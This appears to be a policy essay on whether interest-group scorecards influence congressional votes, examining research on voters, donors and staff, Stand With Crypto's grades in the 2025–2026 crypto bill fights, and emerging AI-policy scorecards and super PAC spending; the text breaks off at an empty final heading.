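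A personalized scorecard would avoid the problem, since the voter's own opinions would decide which votes were right. The political scientists Griffin, Newman and Nickerson tested something similar. They asked more than 2,300 people about five bills the House had already voted on, then told a random half how closely their answers matched their representative's votes. According to CU Boulder's *Research asks* (2019), people with high agreement came to view their representative more favorably, but there was little evidence that people with low agreement punished theirs. Griffin said that agreement "north of 50 percent" was enough to win approval.

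Few participants had very low agreement, so this wasn't a strong test of whether voters punish legislators. But if voters react this way, a legislator whose score drops from 90 to 80 has little to fear from them, and a group might do better to publicize its allies' high scores than its opponents' low ones.

Even strong reactions by individuals mostly cancel out across a district. In the typical district that Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki studied, constituents split about 60 to 40 on a bill. If a representative votes with the majority and support rises by 20 points among the 60 percent and falls by 20 among the 40 percent, the margin of victory grows by 4 points, or 2 points of the vote. An NRA endorsement helped a Republican challenger about as much in 1994. The effect of any one scored vote is probably smaller, because the 20 points come from agreement on all the votes in a survey and most voters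 never hear about a given roll call.

Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki found no evidence that voters reacted more strongly when their representative's vote could decide the outcome, so a group that scores close votes shouldn't expect voters to care more about them. They also found no evidence that abstaining protected representatives from voters' judgment. Members who walk out to avoid a bad grade, as some Democrats may have done on the Holder contempt vote, might therefore gain less with voters than they hope.

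### Donors who reward past votes

A few people who understand a score, such as potential challengers or donors deciding which incumbents to fund, can matter more than thousands who don't. Dave Brat, for example, cited Eric Cantor's Heritage Action score as a reason to run against him.

In *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020) studied whether oil and gas contributions change votes or reward them. They matched contributions to members of Congress with LCV scores for elections from 1990 to 2018. For each pair of consecutive elections, they tested whether members with lower scores at the first received more money at the second, controlling for earlier contributions. They also tested whether members who had received more money then voted against environmental measures more often than their earlier scores would predict.

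Lower scores predicted more money in 13 of the 14 pairs. On average, a score 10 points lower in one election cycle went with about $1,700 more from the industry in the next. The relationship was strongest between 2014 scores and 2016 contributions, at $5,400 for every 10 points. In the other direction, an extra $10,000 in contributions predicted a later LCV score only about a tenth of a point lower. If the industry had been buying votes, this relationship should have been much stronger. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that the companies mostly reward members who have already voted their way.

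Contributions that arrive after a vote could still have influenced it. A member might vote for a pipeline partly because they expect a contribution afterward, and a test of whether earlier contributions change later votes would miss this. But even the difference between a score of 100 and a score of 0 would be worth only about $17,000 at the average rate, which is not much for a congressional campaign.

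A bigger problem for the result is that the models include only scores and contributions, not party, which by 2016 predicted most of a member's LCV score. Low scorers may have received more money simply because the industry gave more to Republicans. Comparing members of the same party would show whether the industry also rewarded individual votes.

Goldberg and colleagues used LCV scores as a convenient record of environmental votes, and they present no evidence that oil companies consult the scores. An oil lobbyist already knows who voted for a pipeline. If companies did use the scorecard, they would favor members with low scores, because they know what LCV wants, unlike most of the people Broockman and colleagues surveyed. LCV would then be helping the industry find the members it wants to keep in office.

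*Cannabis industry campaign expenditures in Colorado, 2005–2021* scored Colorado legislators from −1 to 1 by how often they voted with an industry group's lobbying positions. Every $10,000 that a legislator had received from the industry before the 2017–2018 cycle was associated with a score 0.46 higher in that cycle. The contributions may have changed votes, but the industry may also have given to candidates it expected to agree with it. Cannabis was a fairly new legal industry, so many legislators had little voting record on it for donors to reward. The oil and Colorado results also provide little evidence about the effects of larger sums, such as those the crypto industry's super PACs can spend.

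### What congressional staff pay attention to

A key-vote alert usually reaches a legislator through the staff. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, who typically turn letters, lobbying and party advice into a recommendation on how to vote. They received answers from 101 people in 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 percent. Democrats were overrepresented, but the sample otherwise resembled senior staff in general.

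More than 80 percent of these aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. Concern about primary opponents came last. This counts against the theory that scorecards work by making legislators afraid of a primary, but doesn't refute it. Aides may not like to admit to such a fear, and the survey took place in August 2016, when most of that year's primaries were over. An office that always votes with the NRA may also have no primary opponent.

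The aides said they relied on constituents' opinions, but they were bad at estimating those opinions. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked them what share of their district or state supported each of five policies and compared the answers with estimates from large public surveys. Ninety-one percent of aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides whose bosses expected a close election were generally no more accurate than the others.

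The errors were larger among aides who relied more on conservative and business groups, such as the NRA, the Chamber of Commerce and the Club for Growth, than on liberal groups with mass memberships, such as LCV and the AFL-CIO. The groups may have misled these aides about public opinion, or conservative offices may have sought out groups they agreed with, or both. Aides' own opinions also predicted their errors. If the groups did mislead aides, the NRA could have won senators' votes against background checks by convincing their offices that voters opposed the checks, regardless of the grades it gave them.

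In an experiment within the survey, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues asked aides to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were employees of a large local company, 62 percent of aides considered the letters at least somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 percent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 percent for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Each version went to only 17 to 36 aides, and the differences in how much the letters would affect their advice were less clear. Still, congressional staff may discount letters that an advocacy group asks its members to write, even though contacts from constituents did change votes in Michigan.

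Another experiment estimated how many aides had gained a new perspective on a policy in the past year from talking to a campaign contributor. Aides counted how many items on a list had given them a new perspective, without saying which ones. Half saw four items, such as talking to a business or a union. The other half saw the same four plus talking to a group that had contributed to their boss's campaign. The first group averaged 2.84 items and the second 3.30, which implies that talking to a contributor had given about 45 percent of aides a new perspective. But there were so few aides that the margin of error runs from zero to nearly all of them. The question also didn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conversation.

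None of the survey's main questions was about scores. Aides rated how important various groups' "positions, resources, and information" were when they considered legislation, and several of those groups publish scorecards. An aide who rated LCV as very important might have been thinking of its grades, its research or its volunteers. The survey supports the idea that groups can influence votes by guiding busy offices, but it can't show whether those offices would act differently if the groups stopped grading legislators.

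## The crypto industry's scorecard and the votes of 2025 and 2026

Cryptocurrency is a better test of whether scorecards change votes than the environment or guns, because the parties haven't fully settled their positions on it. In 2025 and 2026 the Senate voted several times on two crypto bills, and Stand With Crypto, an industry-backed group, said in advance that it would score some of those votes. Several Democrats supported a bill at one stage and withheld their votes at another, often within weeks or months. Their convictions and donors probably changed little in that time, so it is easier to separate the effect of a grade from other influences.

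### How Stand With Crypto grades politicians

Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, founded Stand With Crypto. The group claimed more than a million supporters in September 2024 and more than 2.9 million in May 2026. The later figure is about 6 percent of the 52 million Americans it says have owned crypto. Signing up on a website takes little effort, so the total doesn't show how many supporters would choose a senator based on crypto.

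Stand With Crypto (2025) grades politicians from A ("strongly supports crypto") to F ("strongly against crypto"), based partly on their answers to a questionnaire. Like the NRA, it can therefore grade challengers who have never cast a vote. Its profile of a Republican senator, *Marsha Blackburn*, shows that it also counts votes, public statements and cosponsorships.

The group publishes no formula for its grades. Logan Dobson, then its executive director, told the crypto news outlet Unchained in 2024 that votes counted for more than statements, and formal statements for more than offhand remarks. He didn't say which acts earned which grade. He also considered social media posts and conversations with "key stakeholders", and didn't directly answer when asked whether those stakeholders included donors.

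That September the group gave Kamala Harris a B after she briefly mentioned digital assets at a fundraiser. Many people in the industry were furious, and the group changed the grade to N/A. In a post he later deleted, Dobson wrote that the scorecard had highlighted candidates' statements to "showcase the rising power and influence of the crypto voter". A group with that aim has a reason to grade generously, since a long list of As makes crypto voters look powerful.

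The scorecard can also be harsh. Juliana Stratton, a Senate candidate in Illinois, got an F for a single statement criticizing the industry's spending against her, according to the crypto critic Molly White. Representative Sarah Elfreth, a Maryland Democrat, strongly supported crypto legislation in her questionnaire, but Stand With Crypto's *Sarah Elfreth* rates her "strongly against crypto" based on that one statement and three votes. Her votes evidently counted for more than her statement, as Dobson had described.

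### Fairshake's money

The industry's campaign money mostly goes through Fairshake, a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. In January 2026 Fairshake announced it had $193 million in hand for the midterm elections. That included nearly $75 million in new money from Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Schwartz (2026), *Landmark crypto bill clears Senate hurdle but Democrats withhold support*.

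Stand With Crypto denied any affiliation with Fairshake when Unchained asked. But Stand With Crypto's home page at the time showed a total for donations to crypto advocates, and about 99 percent of that money had gone to Fairshake. Stand With Crypto's own political action committee had spent $139.94 in the 2024 election cycle.

A senator who gets an F could reasonably worry about Fairshake, whatever its legal relationship to the scorecard's publisher. But Fairshake's donors can look up roll-call votes themselves, so the senator would have the same worry if nobody published grades. The scorecard would add to the pressure on the senator only if it mobilized voters or gave donors information they didn't already have.

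Fairshake's reputation comes largely from 2024, when crypto money helped defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. In *The Big Crypto Whiff*, a critical article in The American Prospect, Davis-Diver (2026) argues that most of the industry's threats are empty because it usually backs candidates who would win anyway. Backing safe candidates also inflated the ACA's success rate in the 1960s. Still, a senator in a close race might give more weight to Brown's defeat than to the dozens of safe winners.

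### The stablecoin votes of 2025

The GENIUS Act set federal rules for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The CLARITY Act would set wider rules for crypto markets. The table shows the main Senate votes on both. The minimum number of Democratic votes for GENIUS is the total number of yes votes minus 53, the number of Republican senators.

| Date | Vote | Result | Democratic support |
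|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2025 | Take up GENIUS | Failed | Withheld |
| May 19, 2025 | Take up a revised GENIUS | 66–32 | At least 13 votes |
| June 17, 2025 | Pass GENIUS | 68–30 | At least 15 votes |
| January 29, 2026 | CLARITY, Agriculture Committee | Passed | None |
| May 14, 2026 | CLARITY, Banking Committee | 15–9 | 2 votes |
| September 15, 2026 | Take up CLARITY (60 needed) | 49–50, failed | None |

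On June 10, 2025, Stand With Crypto (2025) announced that it would score the coming vote to end debate on GENIUS. Three weeks earlier, 66 senators had voted to take up the bill (Office of Sen. Angela Alsobrooks, *Alsobrooks Statement on Bipartisan Genius ACT Passing KEY Procedural Hurdle*, 2025), six more than were needed to end debate. A week after the announcement, the bill passed with 68 votes, only two more than it had received in that earlier vote.

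The notice could have had a larger effect than this if it stopped some supporters from defecting. Senators may also have expected the group to score the May 19 vote, which it later did, so this isn't a clean comparison between a scored vote and an unscored one.

The larger change came between May 8 and May 19. The first attempt failed after Democrats withheld their support, and press reports collected by the Office of the Senate Republican Leader describe overnight negotiations over the bill's sixth version. The Senate then took up a revised text. The revisions are a more direct explanation than lobbying for why Democrats who had objected to the text stopped blocking it, though crypto lobbyists were surely busy during those eleven days too.

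Stand With Crypto's choice of votes made this bargaining less risky for Democrats. Its profiles of individual senators list three votes on GENIUS: taking up the bill, ending debate and final passage. They leave out the failed vote of May 8, so a Democrat who voted no that day to get a better bill and yes afterward has a perfect record on GENIUS. This is a fair way to treat an ally, but it also means that such a senator had little to fear from the scorecard while holding up the bill.

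The clearest change in a senator's grade over these two years was Mark Warner's. In September 2024, Stand With Crypto listed the Virginia Democrat as anti-crypto, next to Joe Biden. By October 2025, the group's page *Mark Warner* said he "strongly supports crypto", the description that goes with an A, and cited 16 statements and 5 votes. Between those dates, he voted for GENIUS three times and for another bill the group favored.

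His grade rose because his votes and statements changed. He may have wanted a better grade before his 2026 reelection campaign, or he may have liked the revised bill, and his record would look the same either way.

### Two Democrats in the Banking Committee

The CLARITY Act would divide oversight of crypto between two federal agencies and give most of it to the smaller one, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Critics saw this as a way for the industry to avoid strict regulation, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The House passed a version in July 2025 by 294 to 134.

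Senate Democrats wanted ethics rules to stop officials from profiting from crypto, with President Trump and his family chiefly in mind. In January 2026 an ethics amendment failed along party lines in the Agriculture Committee, and no Democrat on the committee voted for the bill. Cory Booker, the Democrats' lead negotiator, said the White House had made it "infinitely harder" to reach an agreement.

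Coinbase was also holding up the bill. That month its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, withdrew his support because of proposed limits on the rewards that companies can pay to people who hold stablecoins. These rewards bring Coinbase a significant share of its revenue. The Banking Committee then postponed its markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Stand With Crypto's chapter leaders also urged the committee to protect the rewards, according to the group's *News & Press*. A busy office that used the group's grades to judge what crypto owners wanted would therefore have gotten a view that closely matched Coinbase's commercial interests.

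Senators Angela Alsobrooks, a Maryland Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, later reached a compromise on the rewards. The committee scheduled its markup for Thursday, May 14. The day before, Stand With Crypto announced that it would add members' votes to its scorecards and said its supporters had called or emailed Congress more than 300,000 times that year (an average of about 560 contacts per member). Banks were lobbying against the compromise, and Kubinec (2026), in *The crypto industry's Clarity Act hits a critical juncture*, mentions reports that members of the American Bankers Association had sent Senate offices more than 8,000 letters opposing it.

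On Wednesday night the industry still expected no Democratic votes. "We went into the markup feeling somewhat defeated," the head of a crypto trade association said, according to Crypto In America's *Inside the Last-Minute Deal That Saved the Clarity Act*. After further negotiations, the committee approved the bill and seven amendments 15 to 9. Alsobrooks and Ruben Gallego of Arizona joined all 13 Republicans in voting yes.

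The two Democrats still seemed likely to vote no after Stand With Crypto gave notice that it would grade the vote. They switched after more bargaining, so the late deal explains their votes better than the grade does. The bill would have passed 13 to 11 without them, but their support made it look bipartisan and kept the negotiations going at little risk to their party.

Alsobrooks and Gallego already had As from Stand With Crypto. But so did Warner and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who sat on the same committee but voted no. All four had good grades to protect and could see the same notice, so the scorecard can't explain why they split.

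Money might explain Gallego's vote better, because Fairshake spent heavily to help him win his Senate seat in 2024. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, argued that the bill was so unpopular that a Democrat would support it only in the hope of Fairshake's money. But Gallego and Alsobrooks won't face voters again until 2030, while Warner voted no even though he was running in 2026, when Fairshake had more money than ever. If fear of the next election had driven these votes, we would expect Warner to be the most likely of the three to support the bill.

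Gratitude for past help is harder to rule out. Gallego had a record on crypto before he reached the Senate. *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*, Diehl's hostile account of the party's record, includes a vote Gallego cast in the House in 2024. Fairshake may have backed him because he already agreed with it. Goldberg and colleagues found a similar pattern among oil companies, which mostly reward legislators for past votes.

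Both senators also had their own reasons to support a bill. Gallego has said that he became interested in crypto because young Black and Latino men in his old House district were talking about it (Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego). Alsobrooks completed Stand With Crypto's questionnaire as a Senate candidate in 2024 and was an original cosponsor of GENIUS. By the time of the markup, she had spent more than nine months negotiating over CLARITY (Office of Sen. Angela Alsobrooks, 2026). Senators who have written part of a compromise will often vote to advance it, whether or not a group grades the vote. Because politicians prefer to cite constituents and principles rather than donors, Alsobrooks's cosponsorship and months of negotiation are better evidence of motive than a statement made afterward.

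### The defeat on the Senate floor

Before the summer recess, the two Democrats told Roll Call that they weren't committed to supporting the bill in the final vote without stronger ethics language. Gallego and Tillis had sent the White House a compromise that, by Gallego's account, would have forced Trump to divest his crypto holdings and allowed state attorneys general to enforce the rules. In July seven Democrats, including Gallego, Alsobrooks, Warner and Cortez Masto, said that the latest Republican text "falls short" on ethics, consumer protection and other points, but promised to keep negotiating (Office of Sen. Catherine Cortez Masto, *Democrats Oppose Current CLARITY Text; WIll Keep Working*, 2026).

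The White House released new ethics language shortly before the floor vote, but critics said it had large loopholes. On September 15 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion to advance the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that four Republicans joined the Democrats in opposition. The Contrarian's *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate* (2026) lists them as Susan Collins, Jerry Moran, Josh Hawley and Tillis. Tillis switched to no only so that Republicans could bring the bill back later, as Harry Reid had done with background checks in 2013.

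Support from the Democratic side fell from at least 15 votes for GENIUS to none on the vote to advance CLARITY. It fell even though senators almost certainly knew that Stand With Crypto was watching, since it had scored the votes on GENIUS and the markup. The industry had also spent $206 million on the midterms by then, more than any other corporate interest, according to Davis-Diver.

GENIUS and CLARITY are different bills, so the fall in support doesn't measure how weak the scorecard was. CLARITY is much broader, and Trump's profits from crypto had become a bigger issue. The vote also came seven weeks before an election, when Democrats had a strong reason to deny the president a victory.

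Gallego and Alsobrooks offer a closer comparison because they faced versions of the same bill in May and September. Neither voted for it the second time, although the industry's past support for them hadn't changed and they were still subject to a scorecard. The unresolved ethics dispute explains this better than anything Stand With Crypto did. The second vote also mattered more, because a yes vote in committee only sent the bill to the floor, while ten more yes votes in September would have brought it much closer to becoming law.

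Even if Tillis had stayed with his party and all seven Democrats who signed the July statement had voted yes, the bill would have had 57 votes, three short of the 60 it needed. To close that gap, a scorecard would have had to change the votes of Democrats who hadn't taken part in the negotiations.

The industry may still have had some influence that the roll call doesn't show. Those seven Democrats negotiated for more than a year over a bill that much of their party disliked, and said they wanted to finish it. They could have kept negotiating to stay on good terms with crypto voters or donors. If so, the industry gained concessions and time even though it won no Democratic votes on the floor. Fairshake's money seems more likely than a letter grade to have had that effect, but the votes and the senators' statements are not enough to establish whether either did.

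The three Republicans who opposed the bill on its merits cited its possible effect on lending by community banks. Collins, who was in a tight race for reelection, evidently thought that the banks' complaints or her voters' doubts mattered more than a crypto group's grade, or that she could vote no without losing much.

### What it cost an A-rated Democrat to vote no

Warner confirmed his vote in a statement excerpted on his office's *Crypto* page, which began by saying he had long believed Congress needed to set clear rules. He had been a model convert by the industry's scorecard, but he opposed the industry's most important bill in committee and on the floor.

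Opposing the industry in committee doesn't seem to have done him much immediate harm. In June 2026, about a month after the markup, crypto and AI super PACs had spent nothing in his race, according to White's publication Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political money. Industry donors had given $534,000 of the $22 million he had raised, or about 2 percent. Fairshake may have thought that he was safe and that attacking him would waste money. It may also have hoped to win him back before the floor vote.

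The other A-rated Democrats had even less reason to expect prompt punishment. Cortez Masto's next election is in 2028. Voters may well forget a procedural vote within two years, and a senator can make up for it by supporting a later version of the bill.

An earlier vote suggests that the grades might survive as well. In May 2024, Warner and Cortez Masto voted against overturning federal guidance on how companies account for the crypto they hold for customers. Stand With Crypto called the attempt "very pro-crypto", but both senators had the group's top rating by October 2025. Stand With Crypto's *Catherine Cortez Masto* cites seven statements and six votes. A senator who knows this can expect the group to forgive a "no" vote, particularly one followed by friendlier votes and statements.

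The group has good reason to forgive them. Republicans can bring CLARITY back, and EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026) reports that Senator Cynthia Lummis was still arguing for it in November 2026. The bill can't reach 60 votes without Democrats. If Stand With Crypto gave Warner, Gallego and the others an F, it could no longer threaten them with one, and its list of supporters in Congress would look very partisan. But if it keeps giving an A to Democrats who blocked its main priority, other senators will learn that they can do the same. It could avoid the choice by leaving the September vote off the scorecard, as it did with the failed GENIUS vote.

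Democrats also had other audiences to consider. The day after the vote, Democracy Defenders Action, an anti-corruption group that had criticized the White House's ethics language, launched its own scorecard, which covers GENIUS among other bills. Cortez Masto got a perfect score despite having voted for GENIUS, so the group evidently didn't count that vote against her. She could cite her crypto rating to crypto owners and this one to opponents of corruption. The new scorecard appeared too late to affect the September vote, but Democrats already knew how many of their supporters felt about Trump's crypto business.

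A researcher could learn more from copies of every senator's profile saved just before and after each scored vote. If grades rarely fell after a no vote, senators had little reason to fear a downgrade. If grades fell for some Democrats but not for others with similar records, the researcher could check whether the downgraded senators were more supportive than the others the next time. The test would still have to account for changes in the bill's text, which have so far predicted Democratic votes better than the group's notices have.

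### A scorecard for patents and copyright

The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), a coalition that favors strong intellectual property rights, grades members of Congress on that issue, which draws less attention than crypto. C4IP's *The Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2026), the third edition since 2024, covers 531 members. It counts roll-call votes, bill sponsorship and public statements over four Congresses, and gives more weight to the latest two.

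The results don't show that C4IP's scorecard has changed any votes. Nearly two-thirds of members got a C or lower, and most of those graded in the previous edition got the same grade or a lower one. C4IP presents this as a sign that Congress takes little interest in the subject. The grades also suggest that two earlier editions hadn't made most members much more active, though members might have done even less without a scorecard.

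Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mazie Hirono joined Chris Coons and Thom Tillis with an A+ in 2026. But members can also earn credit by sponsoring bills and making statements, so a grade can rise without any change in how a member votes. Coons and Tillis had also earned the top grade in earlier editions, and C4IP describes them as continuing their earlier work.

The grades would be a weak incentive even for a member who cared about them. In May 2026 C4IP announced that it had accidentally left six bills out of its analysis. Adding them changed the grades of only two members, Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Gregory Murphy. If six more bills make so little difference, few members would expect their position on any one bill to affect their grade.

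C4IP's scorecard may be more useful as a description of what Congress is considering. C4IP judged 21 of 35 patent bills likely to harm the intellectual property system and 17 of 24 copyright bills likely to help it. A lobbyist for inventors could use those ratings to decide which sponsors to visit. Stand With Crypto's influence, if it has any, may likewise come mostly from conversations its grades help start, but crypto lobbyists can also bring up Fairshake's millions of dollars.

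## The AI scorecards of Congress: what they measure and what they could change

Stand With Crypto could grade senators on a series of roll calls, and Fairshake had $193 million to spend on elections. The people who rate Congress on artificial intelligence have had hardly any votes to grade, and most have no money to spend on elections. They base their ratings mainly on what members have said and which bills they have sponsored or cosponsored. These ratings can show people where members stand, but so far they give members little reason to vote differently.

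### Who rates Congress on AI

In late September 2026 Newsweek published an AI Policy Scorecard covering 537 members of Congress. The magazine used votes, sponsored bills and public statements to place each member on a scale from AI Skeptic to AI Booster, according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI* (2026). The scorecard covers subjects including regulation, jobs and national security. Newsweek isn't asking members to vote for anything, so neither end of its scale is a good grade. A senator whose voters are angry about data centers might welcome the label "skeptic", while one who wants donations from AI companies might prefer "booster".

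Oz Amram's website airiskrecord.org, announced in November, gives members of Congress letter grades based on their public statements, with higher grades for taking more seriously the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress with an A or B. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, graded members first. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade but was less thorough with the House. A similar site, DConAI.org, covers a broader range of topics and charts support over time, but Amram thinks its makers have done less human review.

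Amram's project builds on a January 2026 survey, *What Washington Says About AGI* (Roe, 2026), which used Claude to research every member's statements on AI and an OpenAI model to score them. One score measured how seriously a member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The survey cost about $300, so anyone with a modest budget can now rate Congress.

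OpenPolicy AI, a project by Juhyun Nam and Grady McCarter, scores senators from 0 to 100 percent on how well their records fit five principles from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies. Claude classifies each vote, bill or statement, and a fixed formula turns the classifications into a score. The principles are broad. OpenPolicy AI's *Our Scoring Formula* includes rural access and worker training in its criteria, alongside safety testing and whistleblower protection.

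The AI safety movement's own scorecard was much simpler. *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy (CAIP), rated 30 candidates for president, vice president and the Senate based on their campaign websites. It gave a red light to candidates whose sites didn't mention AI, a yellow light to those who mentioned it, and a green light to those with at least one specific proposal. The ratings didn't depend on whether a proposal would strengthen or weaken regulation, so a candidate who proposed abolishing all AI regulation could also get a green light.

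The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *AI Legislation Scorecard* grades bills rather than legislators. It checks whether a bill limits data collection, requires testing, prohibits especially harmful uses and has strong enforcement. It can't show whether a legislator supports good bills, but a group that wanted to grade legislators could use a similar rubric to decide which bills to score.

| Rating | Evidence | Scale | Consequence of a bad grade |
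|---|---|---|---|
| Newsweek | Votes, bills and statements | AI Skeptic to AI Booster | Publicity |
| airiskrecord.org | Statements | Letter grades | Publicity |
| DConAI.org | Public statements, including social media | Support by topic over time | Publicity |
| OpenPolicy AI | Votes, bills and statements | 0 to 100 percent | Publicity |
| CAIP, 2024 | Campaign websites | Red, yellow or green | CAIP urged voters to contact the candidate |

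None of these scorecards comes with an endorsement or a contribution, whereas AFSCME and the NRA use their ratings to help decide whom to support.

### The same senators on different scales

Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats. Amram gives Van Hollen an A and Schumer a B, and quotes Van Hollen's statement on social media that frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) "pose risks for all of humanity today." On OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians* the two are practically tied, at 79 and 78 percent. The scorecards differ because Amram looks for strong statements about catastrophe, while safety is only one of OpenPolicy AI's five principles, and its formula gives a social media post a fifth of the weight of a floor vote.

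Bernie Sanders's ratings are harder to reconcile. Roe lists him among the members who take both AGI and its dangers seriously, and in September he was planning a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. OpenPolicy AI gives him 80 percent, the same as Tommy Tuberville, a conservative Republican from Alabama, and gives John Thune, the Republican leader, 100 percent.

Exactly 34 senators have a score of 80 percent, probably because the site has little evidence about most of them beyond one vote that nearly all senators cast the same way. The scores would not help a voter learn how Sanders and Tuberville differ on AI.

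### What there is to score

That one vote took place on July 1, 2025. House Republicans had put a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws into the year's main budget bill, and the Senate was considering its own version. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered an amendment to remove the ban. It passed 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting no. Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban in the Senate, also voted to remove it.

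The House never held a separate floor vote on the ban, but one of its committees voted on it separately. In May 2025, Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee proposed removing the ban and lost, 29 to 24, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*. This vote is far more useful to a scorer than the Senate's because it concerned only the ban and divided the members. But it covers only the 53 committee members who voted.

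Republicans tried again later that year with the annual defense bill. Beecher Local's *Debate over AI heats up as GOP scraps moratorium* (2025) reported in December that they had dropped the moratorium, so members did not have to cast a recorded vote on it.

Congress has since introduced many AI bills but held few votes on them. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and several proposals suddenly got more attention. The table shows where the main proposals stood when Congress left for the midterm elections.

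| Proposal | Main provisions | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal (Senate) | Mandatory federal testing of advanced models, with fines of at least $1 million a day | Sponsors were asking for a vote |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune (Senate) | Duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophic harm, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws | Still a draft, with talks at a standstill |
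| Frontier Act, Trahan–Obernolte (House) | Comprehensive federal AI regulation | No floor vote |
| Lieu–Moran (House) | A "kill switch" that people can activate | No floor vote |
| GUARDRAILS Act (House) | Repeal of President Trump's executive order on a national AI framework | 35 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans |

The first four have sponsors from both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Their bill would bar companies from releasing a covered model, even as open source, unless they comply with the testing program, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

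The Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune draft seemed to have the best chance. Sources in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) considered it the only viable option before 2027. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that companies were taking reasonable care. But the negotiators disagreed about how far to go. By September 29, Cruz was telling Everett and Gold, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026), that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

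Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would take no action before the election, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety on November 19. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

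For now, cosponsorship gives a scorer more material than roll calls do. The scores would depend largely on which bills a group chose to count. If it counted only the GUARDRAILS Act, whose cosponsors AIP's *GUARDRAILS Act of 2026* (2026) lists by party, no Republican would earn points for cosponsorship. Members of both parties could score well if it counted the Hawley–Blumenthal and Lieu–Moran bills instead.

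### The money on each side

Two groups have enough money to make a legislator worry about AI policy. Leading the Future, a super PAC, wants a single national framework for AI in place of differing state rules. It had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 from donors including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that also funds Fairshake. Public First Action, a nonprofit with three affiliated PACs, supports stronger safeguards and is more sympathetic to state laws. It had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic that it can spend only on educating the public about AI policy.

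CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) found that Leading the Future and Public First Action had spent at least $44 million on the races of 40 House and Senate candidates by the end of June. It also reported that Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries decided by then, and that Public First Action had backed the winner in 10 of its 11 races. As with Fairshake and the ACA, these success rates are weak evidence of the groups' influence if they mostly back likely winners.

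The race that Public First Action lost was the most informative. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, had helped lead the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, and he lost. Yet Leading the Future says it supports the RAISE Act as enacted, after Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting rules and penalties. CNBC reports that the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

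A state legislator who followed that race might conclude that voting for a moderate AI law is safe but writing a strict one is dangerous. The money would then affect how legislators draft bills, which a scorecard of roll calls would not measure. Other explanations for Bores's defeat are possible, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that the day's primaries had done little to silence candidates who favored safety regulation.

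Neither group rewards only one side of the debate over whether to regulate AI. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported that all three Democrats whom Leading the Future had just endorsed said AI needed regulation. Public First Action's first advertisement supported Blackburn, who had led the fight against the ban on state laws but was now sponsoring a bill to enact the national framework Trump had called for.

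Public First Action also sends candidates a questionnaire on topics such as transparency, whistleblowers and the balance between federal and state rules, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). This is probably the nearest thing in AI policy to an NRA grade, because challengers can fill it in too and a group with money reads the answers. Demand Progress, a progressive group, instead has a website that shows which candidates have benefited from Leading the Future's spending, so that voters can hold the money against them, according to Common Dreams' *AI Money Watch*.

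### What the evidence predicts

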